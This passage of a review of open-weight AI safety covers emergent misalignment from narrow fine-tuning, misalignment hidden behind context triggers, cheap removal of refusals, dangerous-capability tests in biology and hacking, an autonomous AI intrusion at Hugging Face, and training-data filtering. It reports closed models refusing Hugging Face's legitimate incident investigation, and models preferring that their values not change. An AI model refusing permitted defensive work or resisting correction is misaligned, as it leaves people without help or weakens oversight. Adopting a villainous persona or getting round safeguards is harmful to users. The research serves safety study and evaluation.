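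Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned on other subjects. The two results are compatible, because a model whose training stops early fits its data less closely. They also found that the change varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would be worst.

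### Characters inside the model

A leading explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its pre-training text, and that narrow fine-tuning can strengthen one of them. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates a model's internal activity into a large number of features. Theirs found 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested each one by adding it to the activity of the running model:

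h' = h + αd

Here h is the activity at one layer, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. They identified ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the most powerful feature, which they call the toxic persona, made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. Subtracting it from a misaligned version reduced the misalignment.

In ordinary text, the toxic persona feature was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. This suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice could lower the loss by strengthening a villainous persona, since a villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give such advice. Strengthening that persona would also bring out its other habits. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of o3-mini for insecure code, and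 the model then referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as much as 62%, and adjusting them brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. They traced the features to a sample of one million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These stories are a plausible origin, though a match between a feature and a story doesn't prove that the story produced the feature.

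A full explanation also has to cover why the model doesn't just learn to write insecure code without changing in other ways. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises one answer, which is that the broad change is more stable than the narrow one, gives a lower loss and has more influence on how the model predicts pre-training text.

### How little training reversed the change

Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Between 120 and 200 examples removed nearly all the misalignment they could measure. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that version still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the misaligned character without fully reversing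 the effects of training on insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues checked more carefully for misalignment that remained after further training, using prompts that resembled the original training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was ten times higher but still only 0.41%.

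Mixing the good and bad examples in a single training set hid the problem instead. With 20% insecure code in the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. With the instruction about Python strings, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result by training GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest of which were normal. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

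They also found a weakness in the teaching control. GPT-4.1 had been trained to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for a legitimate purpose, and it behaved normally on the usual questions. But when the new question was also framed as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. A harmless purpose in the training data may therefore confine the damage to certain contexts without preventing it.

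A developer who runs only standard tests could miss all of this, much as Perplexity at first missed the refusals that came back when it rounded R1 1776's weights.

### The pull of pre-training

A few thousand fine-tuning examples have to compete with trillions of tokens of pre-training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to send them back towards what they learned in pre-training. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. Let |D_i| be the size of dataset i, and ΔK_i the amount by which a small disturbance moves the model away from that dataset. Then

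|D_i| × ΔK_i ≈ the same value for every dataset

They compare this to two springs in a row, where the stiffer spring stretches less. If a developer pre-trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on 15 million, then by this formula a disturbance would move the model a million times further from the fine-tuning data than from the pre-training data. The figure is only illustrative, because the theory assumes idealised compression and treats all the data as one set, whereas in practice fine-tuning comes last and can have an outsized effect.

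The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama base models on three equal portions of data and saved a version after each. They then compared how hard it was to train an earlier version to imitate a later one with how hard it was to train a later version to imitate an earlier one. The later versions imitating earlier ones had a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the difference was sometimes tiny.

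In another, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models given more safe examples were safer at first but less safe than the others after the unsafe examples. Safety fell quickly and then levelled off. Positive and negative film reviews produced the same pattern. The initial fall steepened with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pre-training.

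Ji and colleagues trained these models towards the opposite behaviour, so none of them drifted back unprompted. Unsafe answers are also not the same as pre-training text, so the quick fall is only indirect evidence of a return to pre-training. Their largest model had just 13 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models of up to 671 billion parameters and found that those better aligned at the start lost more alignment when trained on insecure code, even after allowing for size. This fits the idea that better-aligned models have more alignment to lose, but Schreiber and Goldstein warn that it may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

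Mazeika and colleagues found another kind of resistance. The larger a model was, the more its choices opposed futures in which its own preferences had changed. The models were answering hypothetical questions, so this is not evidence that a larger model's weights are harder to alter.

### Values that the next person can replace

This fragility affects outsiders who fine-tune a model as much as the original developer, though people usually discuss it as the developer's problem. Ji and colleagues warn that if alignment becomes easy to reverse, openly released models will become much easier to misuse. But if a charity trains an open-weight model to be loving and posts the result, anyone can also retrain it to be cruel. If a government trains a model to favour its own priorities, a dissident can undo the work and share the corrected copy.

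The outsider may even be at a disadvantage. In the formula that Ji and colleagues propose, the effect of the smallest dataset weakens the most when something disturbs the model, and an outsider's dataset is usually the smallest. The reversal of emergent misalignment fits this. Producing the villainous character took 6,000 examples of insecure code, while suppressing it took at most 200 examples of secure code, perhaps because OpenAI's much larger post-training had already taught GPT-4o how to be an ordinary assistant. Training a model out of its developer's chosen character may therefore take far more data than restoring that character.

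The characters trained in *Open Character Training* held up well against prompts designed to break them, but prompts don't change the weights, so this is weak evidence of how well the characters would survive more fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning could plausibly weaken a new character, as it can weaken a model's refusals. An outsider who wants to prevent such changes has to keep the weights private and offer the model only as a service, as closed developers do.

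A change of values can still be useful to the person who makes it. Answering questions doesn't undo the change, and someone who controls the only copy in use can choose not to retrain the model. Easy reversal matters mainly when many people can retrain it, or when its owner keeps training it for new tasks.

### Shifting behaviour and specifying values

Fine-tuning easily changes a model's behaviour, sometimes much more broadly than the training data would suggest. There is less evidence that an outsider can specify values that hold in new situations, and it comes from much smaller models. The work on the 11 characters and the citizens' assembly used models with at most 8 billion parameters, while researchers have seen unintended changes in models with hundreds of billions. Larger models have more consistent preferences, according to Mazeika and colleagues. That might help a new value spread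 through all of a model's behaviour, or it might make the old values harder to displace.

Emergent misalignment is dangerous because training on narrow examples changes a model's behavior broadly, and the same effect is probably why character training works. If a model learned only the narrow lesson in each example, a ten-sentence constitution and a few thousand conversations would make it loving only on the subjects they covered. Research on persona features suggests that fine-tuning can instead strengthen a character the model already knows, along with that character's other habits. Most of this evidence concerns villains, so applying it to good characters is a guess, but this mechanism would explain why such short constitutions have such wide effects.

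If so, familiar characters should be the easiest to install. Pre-training text is full of comedians, flatterers and kind advisers. It contains fewer examples of, say, an assistant that promotes a company's products but always volunteers what it knows about their safety problems. A trainer who wanted that combination might get the nearest familiar character, such as a salesman, along with some habits nobody chose. Graham and colleagues' experiment with answers about economics had a mild version of this problem.

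Tests of conflicting values would reveal more than tests of style. The flourishing and loving characters should respond differently when an honest answer would hurt someone. A researcher could give both versions of a model many such cases, some in conversation and some during coding tasks, then repeat the test after fine-tuning each version on unrelated data. If the flourishing version kept favoring honesty and the loving version kept favoring comfort, that would be good evidence that a short constitution can set a model's priorities as well as its tone.

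## gpt-oss, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 tested for the harm they could do

Someone who wants help with an attack needs only a capable model that complies, not one with a new character. Removing Kimi K2.5's refusals cost less than $500 in computing. The danger such a model adds depends on what it can do and on what the same person could already get elsewhere. Developers and governments tried to measure both in 2025 and 2026, mostly in biology and hacking.

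### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make a nearly finished version as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch. The researchers made a version that refused almost nothing, then trained versions to perform as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They released none of these versions.

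The researchers tested whether gpt-oss could reach "High" capability, a level defined in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for tracking dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. For comparison, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

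| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Lower | Significantly higher |

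The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline on the long written answers, but it did worse than experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed, even after training on examples made for this purpose. That matters because a novice in a laboratory needs this kind of help.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI's summary that gpt-oss underperforms o3 therefore fits OpenAI's own biology tests better than SecureBio's.

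Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. The researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles solved by breaking into a program or system to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the model improved slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In five simulated networks, four of them easy, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and more security training did not fix these.

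An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success in one attempt and α is below 1 if repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. If p is 5% and the attempts are independent (α = 1), 27 attempts give a 75% chance. If α is 0.5, it takes about 730. From gpt-oss's actual results, the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be affordable for someone searching a program's code on their own computer, but an intruder who makes hundreds of attempts on a live system is likely to attract attention.

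OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent, and then released the weights.

The result is probably a good estimate of what a capable group could have done with gpt-oss in 2025, but "worst-case" is too strong a name for it. The training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers gave the model only simple tools. However, they used OpenAI's own training methods and software, which few attackers could match. The result is a weaker guide to what people could do with gpt-oss once better tools became available.

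### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI based its decision partly on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If s is the new model's score on a dangerous task and b is the best score among the open models already available, a simple measure is

marginal capability = max(0, s − b)

On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The fine-tuned version scored somewhat higher than the other open models, but Wallace and colleagues had not retrained those models or given them the same tools, so the real difference was probably smaller than the measured one.

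The baseline also changed while OpenAI was testing. The company first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Then Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and the model card presents their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. These releases made gpt-oss look safer, although it was no less capable.

This leads to the main objection to relying on marginal risk. If each new model slightly raises the best available score, from s₀ to s₁ and so on, the separate increases add up:

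(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₀

Ten releases that each add three points add thirty in total, though every developer can truthfully say it added little. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well, because a series of small steps could take open models to a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

An absolute limit, such as a rule against releasing any model at the High level, avoids the problem, but a developer that holds back alone when people can already download an equally capable model gives up the benefits of a release and prevents little harm. Marginal risk is therefore the better measure of what one release will change. Absolute risk is more useful for deciding whether releases should continue at all, though a single company has little influence over that.

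The baseline can also decide whether an open release is found to add harmful capability. A closed model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards, because its developer can ban users or fix weaknesses. That extent is harder to measure than the model's capability. If closed models counted in full, hardly any open release would add capability, since open models trail closed ones.

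### The safety gap

Few organisations could repeat OpenAI's test. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, offers a cheaper measure. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying two scores:

E = accuracy × compliance

For biology, accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge that the model answers correctly. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of 283 openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is E without the model's safeguards minus E with them.

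The largest model in the study, Llama 3.1 405B, had an accuracy of 0.85 in both conditions. Its compliance rose from 0.03 to 0.80 after the researchers removed its safeguards, so the gap is

(0.85 × 0.80) − (0.85 × 0.03) ≈ 0.65

The table gives the same calculation for several models, all after the same removal procedure.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance, intact | Compliance, safeguards removed | E, safeguards removed | Gap |
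|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. This holds between the smallest and largest models in each family, but not at every step between them. The gap for Llama 3.3 70B is smaller than for the 8-billion-parameter model because the intact 70B model already complied with 18% of the requests. Llama 3.1 70B, which complied with 39% while intact, has a gap of only about 0.34. Among the Llama models in the table, E after removal rises steadily with size.

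A small gap can also mean either that a model's safeguards survive the removal procedure or that they were weak from the start, as with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which complied with three-quarters of the requests before removal. The gap is useful for judging how far a test of the intact model would understate the danger, but E after removal is a better measure of the danger itself.

Larger models scored higher because they knew more and because they complied more often once their safeguards were gone. Their higher compliance may partly reflect how well the removal procedure worked on each model. However, guessing makes the scores understate the difference between large and small models. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would still score about 0.25. Correcting for this lowers the gap from 0.32 to 0.24 for the smallest Llama but only from 0.65 to 0.62 for the largest.

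The more serious limitation is that nobody checked whether the answers to the dangerous requests were correct. A model could do well on the multiple-choice questions and still give instructions that don't work, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may then be too high. Expert marking would be more direct, but a public set of correct answers would itself be dangerous. The researchers did check answers to ordinary trivia questions. After the removal, the quality of those answers fell least in the largest and most capable Llama, from 0.97 to 0.92, compared with a fall from 0.80 to 0.58 in the smallest.

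### What GLM-5.2 refused

Removing a model's safeguards matters less if it already complies with harmful requests. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks and none of its dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The Next Web reported these results in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing a report by TechCrunch.

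The US government's test results were more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when evaluators used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

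If SaferAI's tasks also left out any malicious purpose, the two sets of results agree. Refusals that depend on stated intent mostly stop people who admit what they are planning. Developers would struggle to do much better through training alone, because a company testing its own software and a criminal attacking it may make the same request. Developers of closed models can also check who their customers are and monitor what they do over time.

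GLM-5.2 was worse at hacking than the best American models. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws in Google Chrome's browser engine into working exploits. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the three American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, but left their trained refusals in place. It did not test an altered version of GLM-5.2.

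These figures compare what the models can do, but the public may get less from a model if its provider blocks some of the work. By the logic of FAR.AI's measure, a model with a higher score can therefore be less useful to them than one with a lower score. For example, if Opus 4.8's normal safeguards stopped more than 44% of what it could otherwise achieve on ExploitBench, a user without special access would get less from it than from GLM-5.2, which blocked nothing.

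The security firm Irregular tested a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model did best on self-contained technical tasks and less well on multi-stage attacks and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. Gpt-oss had also been better at separate puzzles than at attacking a whole network.

### Kimi K3 in a simulated company network

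Kimi K3 got further. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it together in July, in the days before Moonshot published its weights.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Full control of the browser engine, 41 tasks | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress in a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

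K3's 32% is the share of available points it earned, not the share of exploits it completed. ExploitBench awards points for 16 abilities on each task, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. K3 collected about five of the 16 on average and never achieved the last and most serious one. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this test and 21.4% in CAISI's earlier one, so a difference of two or three points between models on this benchmark means little.

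The evaluators switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models, as in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2. K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work.

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 45%. TechInformed points out that the later steps are harder, requiring longer sequences of actions and more specialised knowledge. K3 reached step 17 on average, so it was less than halfway through the difficult work.

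The evaluators allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. At Moonshot's prices, that many tokens would cost about $30 if nearly all were input that K3 had recently processed, and $1,500 if all were output. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack, so even $1,500 is within the range an expert might charge. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the cost per success would be between $300 and $15,000.

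The test conditions favored the attacker. The evaluators planted an attack path through the network and gave K3 initial access. No defenders were watching, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. This is reasonable, though a real company of that kind might not have a complete path for K3 to find.

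The result also illustrates the rising baseline. In August 2025, every model in OpenAI's test, including o3, failed without hints on four easy networks and one of medium difficulty. Less than a year later, K3, which anyone would soon be able to download, could sometimes finish a 32-step attack. The tests are different, so they don't give a rate of progress, but capability has clearly increased. K3 added noticeable capability over GLM-5.2, but none over the closed models that had already completed the same attack.

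Z.ai treated its next model, GLM-5.3, as a greater risk. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that outside security partners took part in the testing. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with very few restrictions. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates.

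### Defensive use at Hugging Face

The same abilities also help people defend computer systems, and the best evidence is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI system carried out the intrusion from beginning to end. The system accessed some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the AI had tampered with the public models on the site.

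To investigate, Hugging Face needed a model that could read the attacker's material, including real attack commands and the code used to break in. It first tried leading closed models. Their providers' guardrails could not distinguish an investigation from an attack and blocked the material, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). CBS News reported that Claude Opus and Claude Fable were among the models that blocked it. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries, according to Fortune (2026). The company closed the weakness and removed the intruder.

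Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites tests by Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding software flaws. CAISI had found it well behind at building exploits. That mix of skills could help defenders more than attackers, though finding flaws is useful to both.

This is only one case, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Its experience also partly supports better access to closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their most capable models for security work, and a company that had registered in advance might not have needed GLM-5.2. But a victim may not have registered, and may not want to send evidence of a break-in to another company while it is still investigating. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the attacking system in this case was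 made up of models it was evaluating, so some victims could end up asking the attacker's developer for help.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to handle (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A social media post like this is much weaker evidence than a company's account of its own investigation.

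Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". According to The Next Web, Papadatos argues that a criminal group can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital cannot.

Papadatos is right that Hugging Face is a poor guide to how an ordinary victim would cope, because it employs people who can run a very large model at short notice. A hospital would usually have to rely on a security company, but that company could use open models for many clients, which would spread the benefit more widely than he implies. His point is stronger for flaws that only the hospital can fix, because finding them quickly doesn't make old equipment easier to replace. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will probably depend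 on the kind of target, and a single investigation can't settle it.

### Measured capability and documented harm

None of these tests shows that anyone has used a modified open-weight model to harm people. A test measures what a model can do under chosen conditions, while harm also requires someone to use it successfully against a real target. To show that open weights contributed to an attack, investigators would have to find out which model the attacker used, whether someone had altered it, and whether the attack would have been harder without it. That last question, the marginal risk, is difficult to answer even with a full record of what happened.

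Two well-documented incidents from 2026 involved closed models. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. CBS News notes that Anthropic could detect this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. Nobody can monitor a model on a private computer in the same way. The count of confirmed incidents therefore probably understates misuse of open models much more than misuse of closed ones, and a short list of incidents would be weak evidence that open models are safe.

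The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face do not by themselves show harmful use, because people download them for many reasons, including research and annoyance at needless refusals. Axios warned in June that users could remove GLM-5.2's safety controls and adapt it to new tasks, but its report did not describe an attack.

Demonstrations have a similar limit. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of an unmodified Kimi K2.6, which then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. This is good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but poor evidence of how much an attacker would gain, because the instructions may be wrong or may repeat what is already easy to find. Mindgard also sells protection against such failures.

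Better tests could narrow the gap between the two kinds of evidence. Evaluators could ask equally skilled people to attack a defended network, giving some K3, others a closed model with its normal safeguards, and others ordinary hacking tools. If the K3 group succeeded more often than both other groups, the difference would measure fairly directly what K3's release had added. Evaluators could also give GLM-5.2 or K3 to some defenders, to see whether any advantage the attackers had lasts when both sides use the same model.

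## Kimi K3.1 Pro and training data filtered before release

A developer can limit an open-weight model's abilities only before it publishes the weights. Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026. The Indian Express reported that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning environments while trying to keep its general coding skills. Moonshot said its aim was "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

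On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. K3.1 Pro still did better than Kimi K3.

### The effect on K3.1 Pro

The filtered version failed on 19.0% of the test and the unfiltered one on 9.5%, so the measures doubled the failure rate. This matters less to an attacker who can try again. If every problem had the same 81% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of solving it in two attempts would be

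1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%

which is higher than the unfiltered model's score, though real attempts are not fully independent.

Moonshot also published cyber scores for other models. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reproduces them. A dash means there is no score.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
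| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | – | 85.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | – |

K3.1 Pro scored below all three closed models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so by these figures Moonshot achieved its aim of not extending the frontier. But almost any open release would meet that aim, because open models nearly always trail closed ones, and the limit rises whenever a closed model improves. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was responding to the attack.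 A future open model could have the same ability and still meet Moonshot's aim.

The comparison with other open models is more useful. If people could already download the version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that Moonshot tested, the marginal capability of K3.1 Pro on the internal test is

without filtering: max(0, 90.5 − 85.7) = 4.8

with filtering: max(0, 81.0 − 85.7) = 0

Filtering may have determined whether K3.1 Pro became the most capable open model on this one test. But an attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can use DeepSeek's open model. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that the DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two simulated network attacks run by the company Vals. OpenAI's Daybreak, a cyber model available only to trusted partners, completed 81%. An attack with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3.

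### Why K3.1 Pro still improved at hacking

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in the British and American governments' July test, and K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% in Moonshot's own test. The tests may have been set up differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. K3 could already complete a 32-step network attack in one attempt out of ten. If Moonshot started from K3's weights, removing cyber material from the later training gave the model less additional practice but could not remove what K3 had already learned. Moonshot also gave K3.1 Pro much more reinforcement learning in hundreds of other areas, and better general coding probably made it better at hacking too.

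Casper and colleagues list as an open problem how well filtering can limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as offensive hacking is to defensive cybersecurity. The result for K3.1 Pro suggests that filtering late in training has a fairly small effect.

All the figures for K3.1 Pro come from Moonshot. Maier calls the announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, a launch post rather than a technical report, though he finds its account of the cyber measures unusually frank. He also noted that outsiders could not check the numbers until the weights were released. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the weights became available on 4 November. As of early December, nobody appears to have published an independent cyber test of the model or an attempt to train the missing skill back into it.

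### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

The best public evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which applied it much earlier, before the model had learned anything. Researchers from the UK's AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They tried to use filtering to keep models ignorant of biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to knowledge about biological weapons.

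Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, which decides whether each document is really about the unwanted topics. The keyword search takes little compute but also flags harmless documents, some of which the classifier lets through.

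The models were trained first on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens of more specialised material. In the second phase, the keyword search flagged about 94 of every 1,000 documents. The classifier cleared about 44 of these, leaving about 50 to remove.

For the most heavily filtered model, the researchers used only the keyword filter and removed everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. For another model, they used the keyword filter alone in the first phase and added the classifier in the second, where they removed 4.96% of the documents. Both approaches therefore removed a lot of harmless text, which the researchers accepted because they wanted to miss as little of the dangerous material as possible.

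Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation. It ran on 80 H100 processors for about a day and a half, or about 2,880 processor-hours, which would cost about $7,500 at $2.60 an hour. A company with a data set of 15 trillion tokens would pay far more, but filtering would still probably be a small part of its costs.

### The effect on ordinary skills

O'Brien and colleagues found no noticeable loss of skills unrelated to the filtered topics. They tested 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, along with common sense and the ability to follow a long passage. They acknowledge that removing so much data could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. A medical researcher would also want to know how well the model does on biology closely related to the removed topics, where an over-cautious filter is most likely to hurt performance.

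The standard test of this kind of biology is multiple choice, with four options per question, but always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

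### Ten thousand steps of further training

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with only post-training defences. Fine-tuning on harmless text, in this case Wikipedia articles, quickly broke the post-training defences but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing biology.

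This is a much better result than for refusals, which ten examples were enough to remove from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In absolute terms it is still a small amount of training. The models had originally learned from 550 billion tokens, and

550 × 10⁹ / (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 1,800

so the attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost less than $100 at the same rate as before. Anyone who can pay for 10,000 steps can pay for 50,000.

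The researchers accept this and argue that data would be the main obstacle. Their 24,453 documents had already been assembled by another team, which reported spending more than $200,000 on its data and tests. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to collect good training data, and more for truly dangerous material. They also say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a data set relates to its effect.

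Their argument is convincing for a single attacker with little expertise. It weakens over time, because the first group to assemble a good data set could share it, as people share models with the refusals removed. Filtering might also barely slow a state with its own biologists.

O'Brien and colleagues also carried out the attacks on their own defence. They made the attacks as strong as they could, but they point out that such tests can only set a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

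### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

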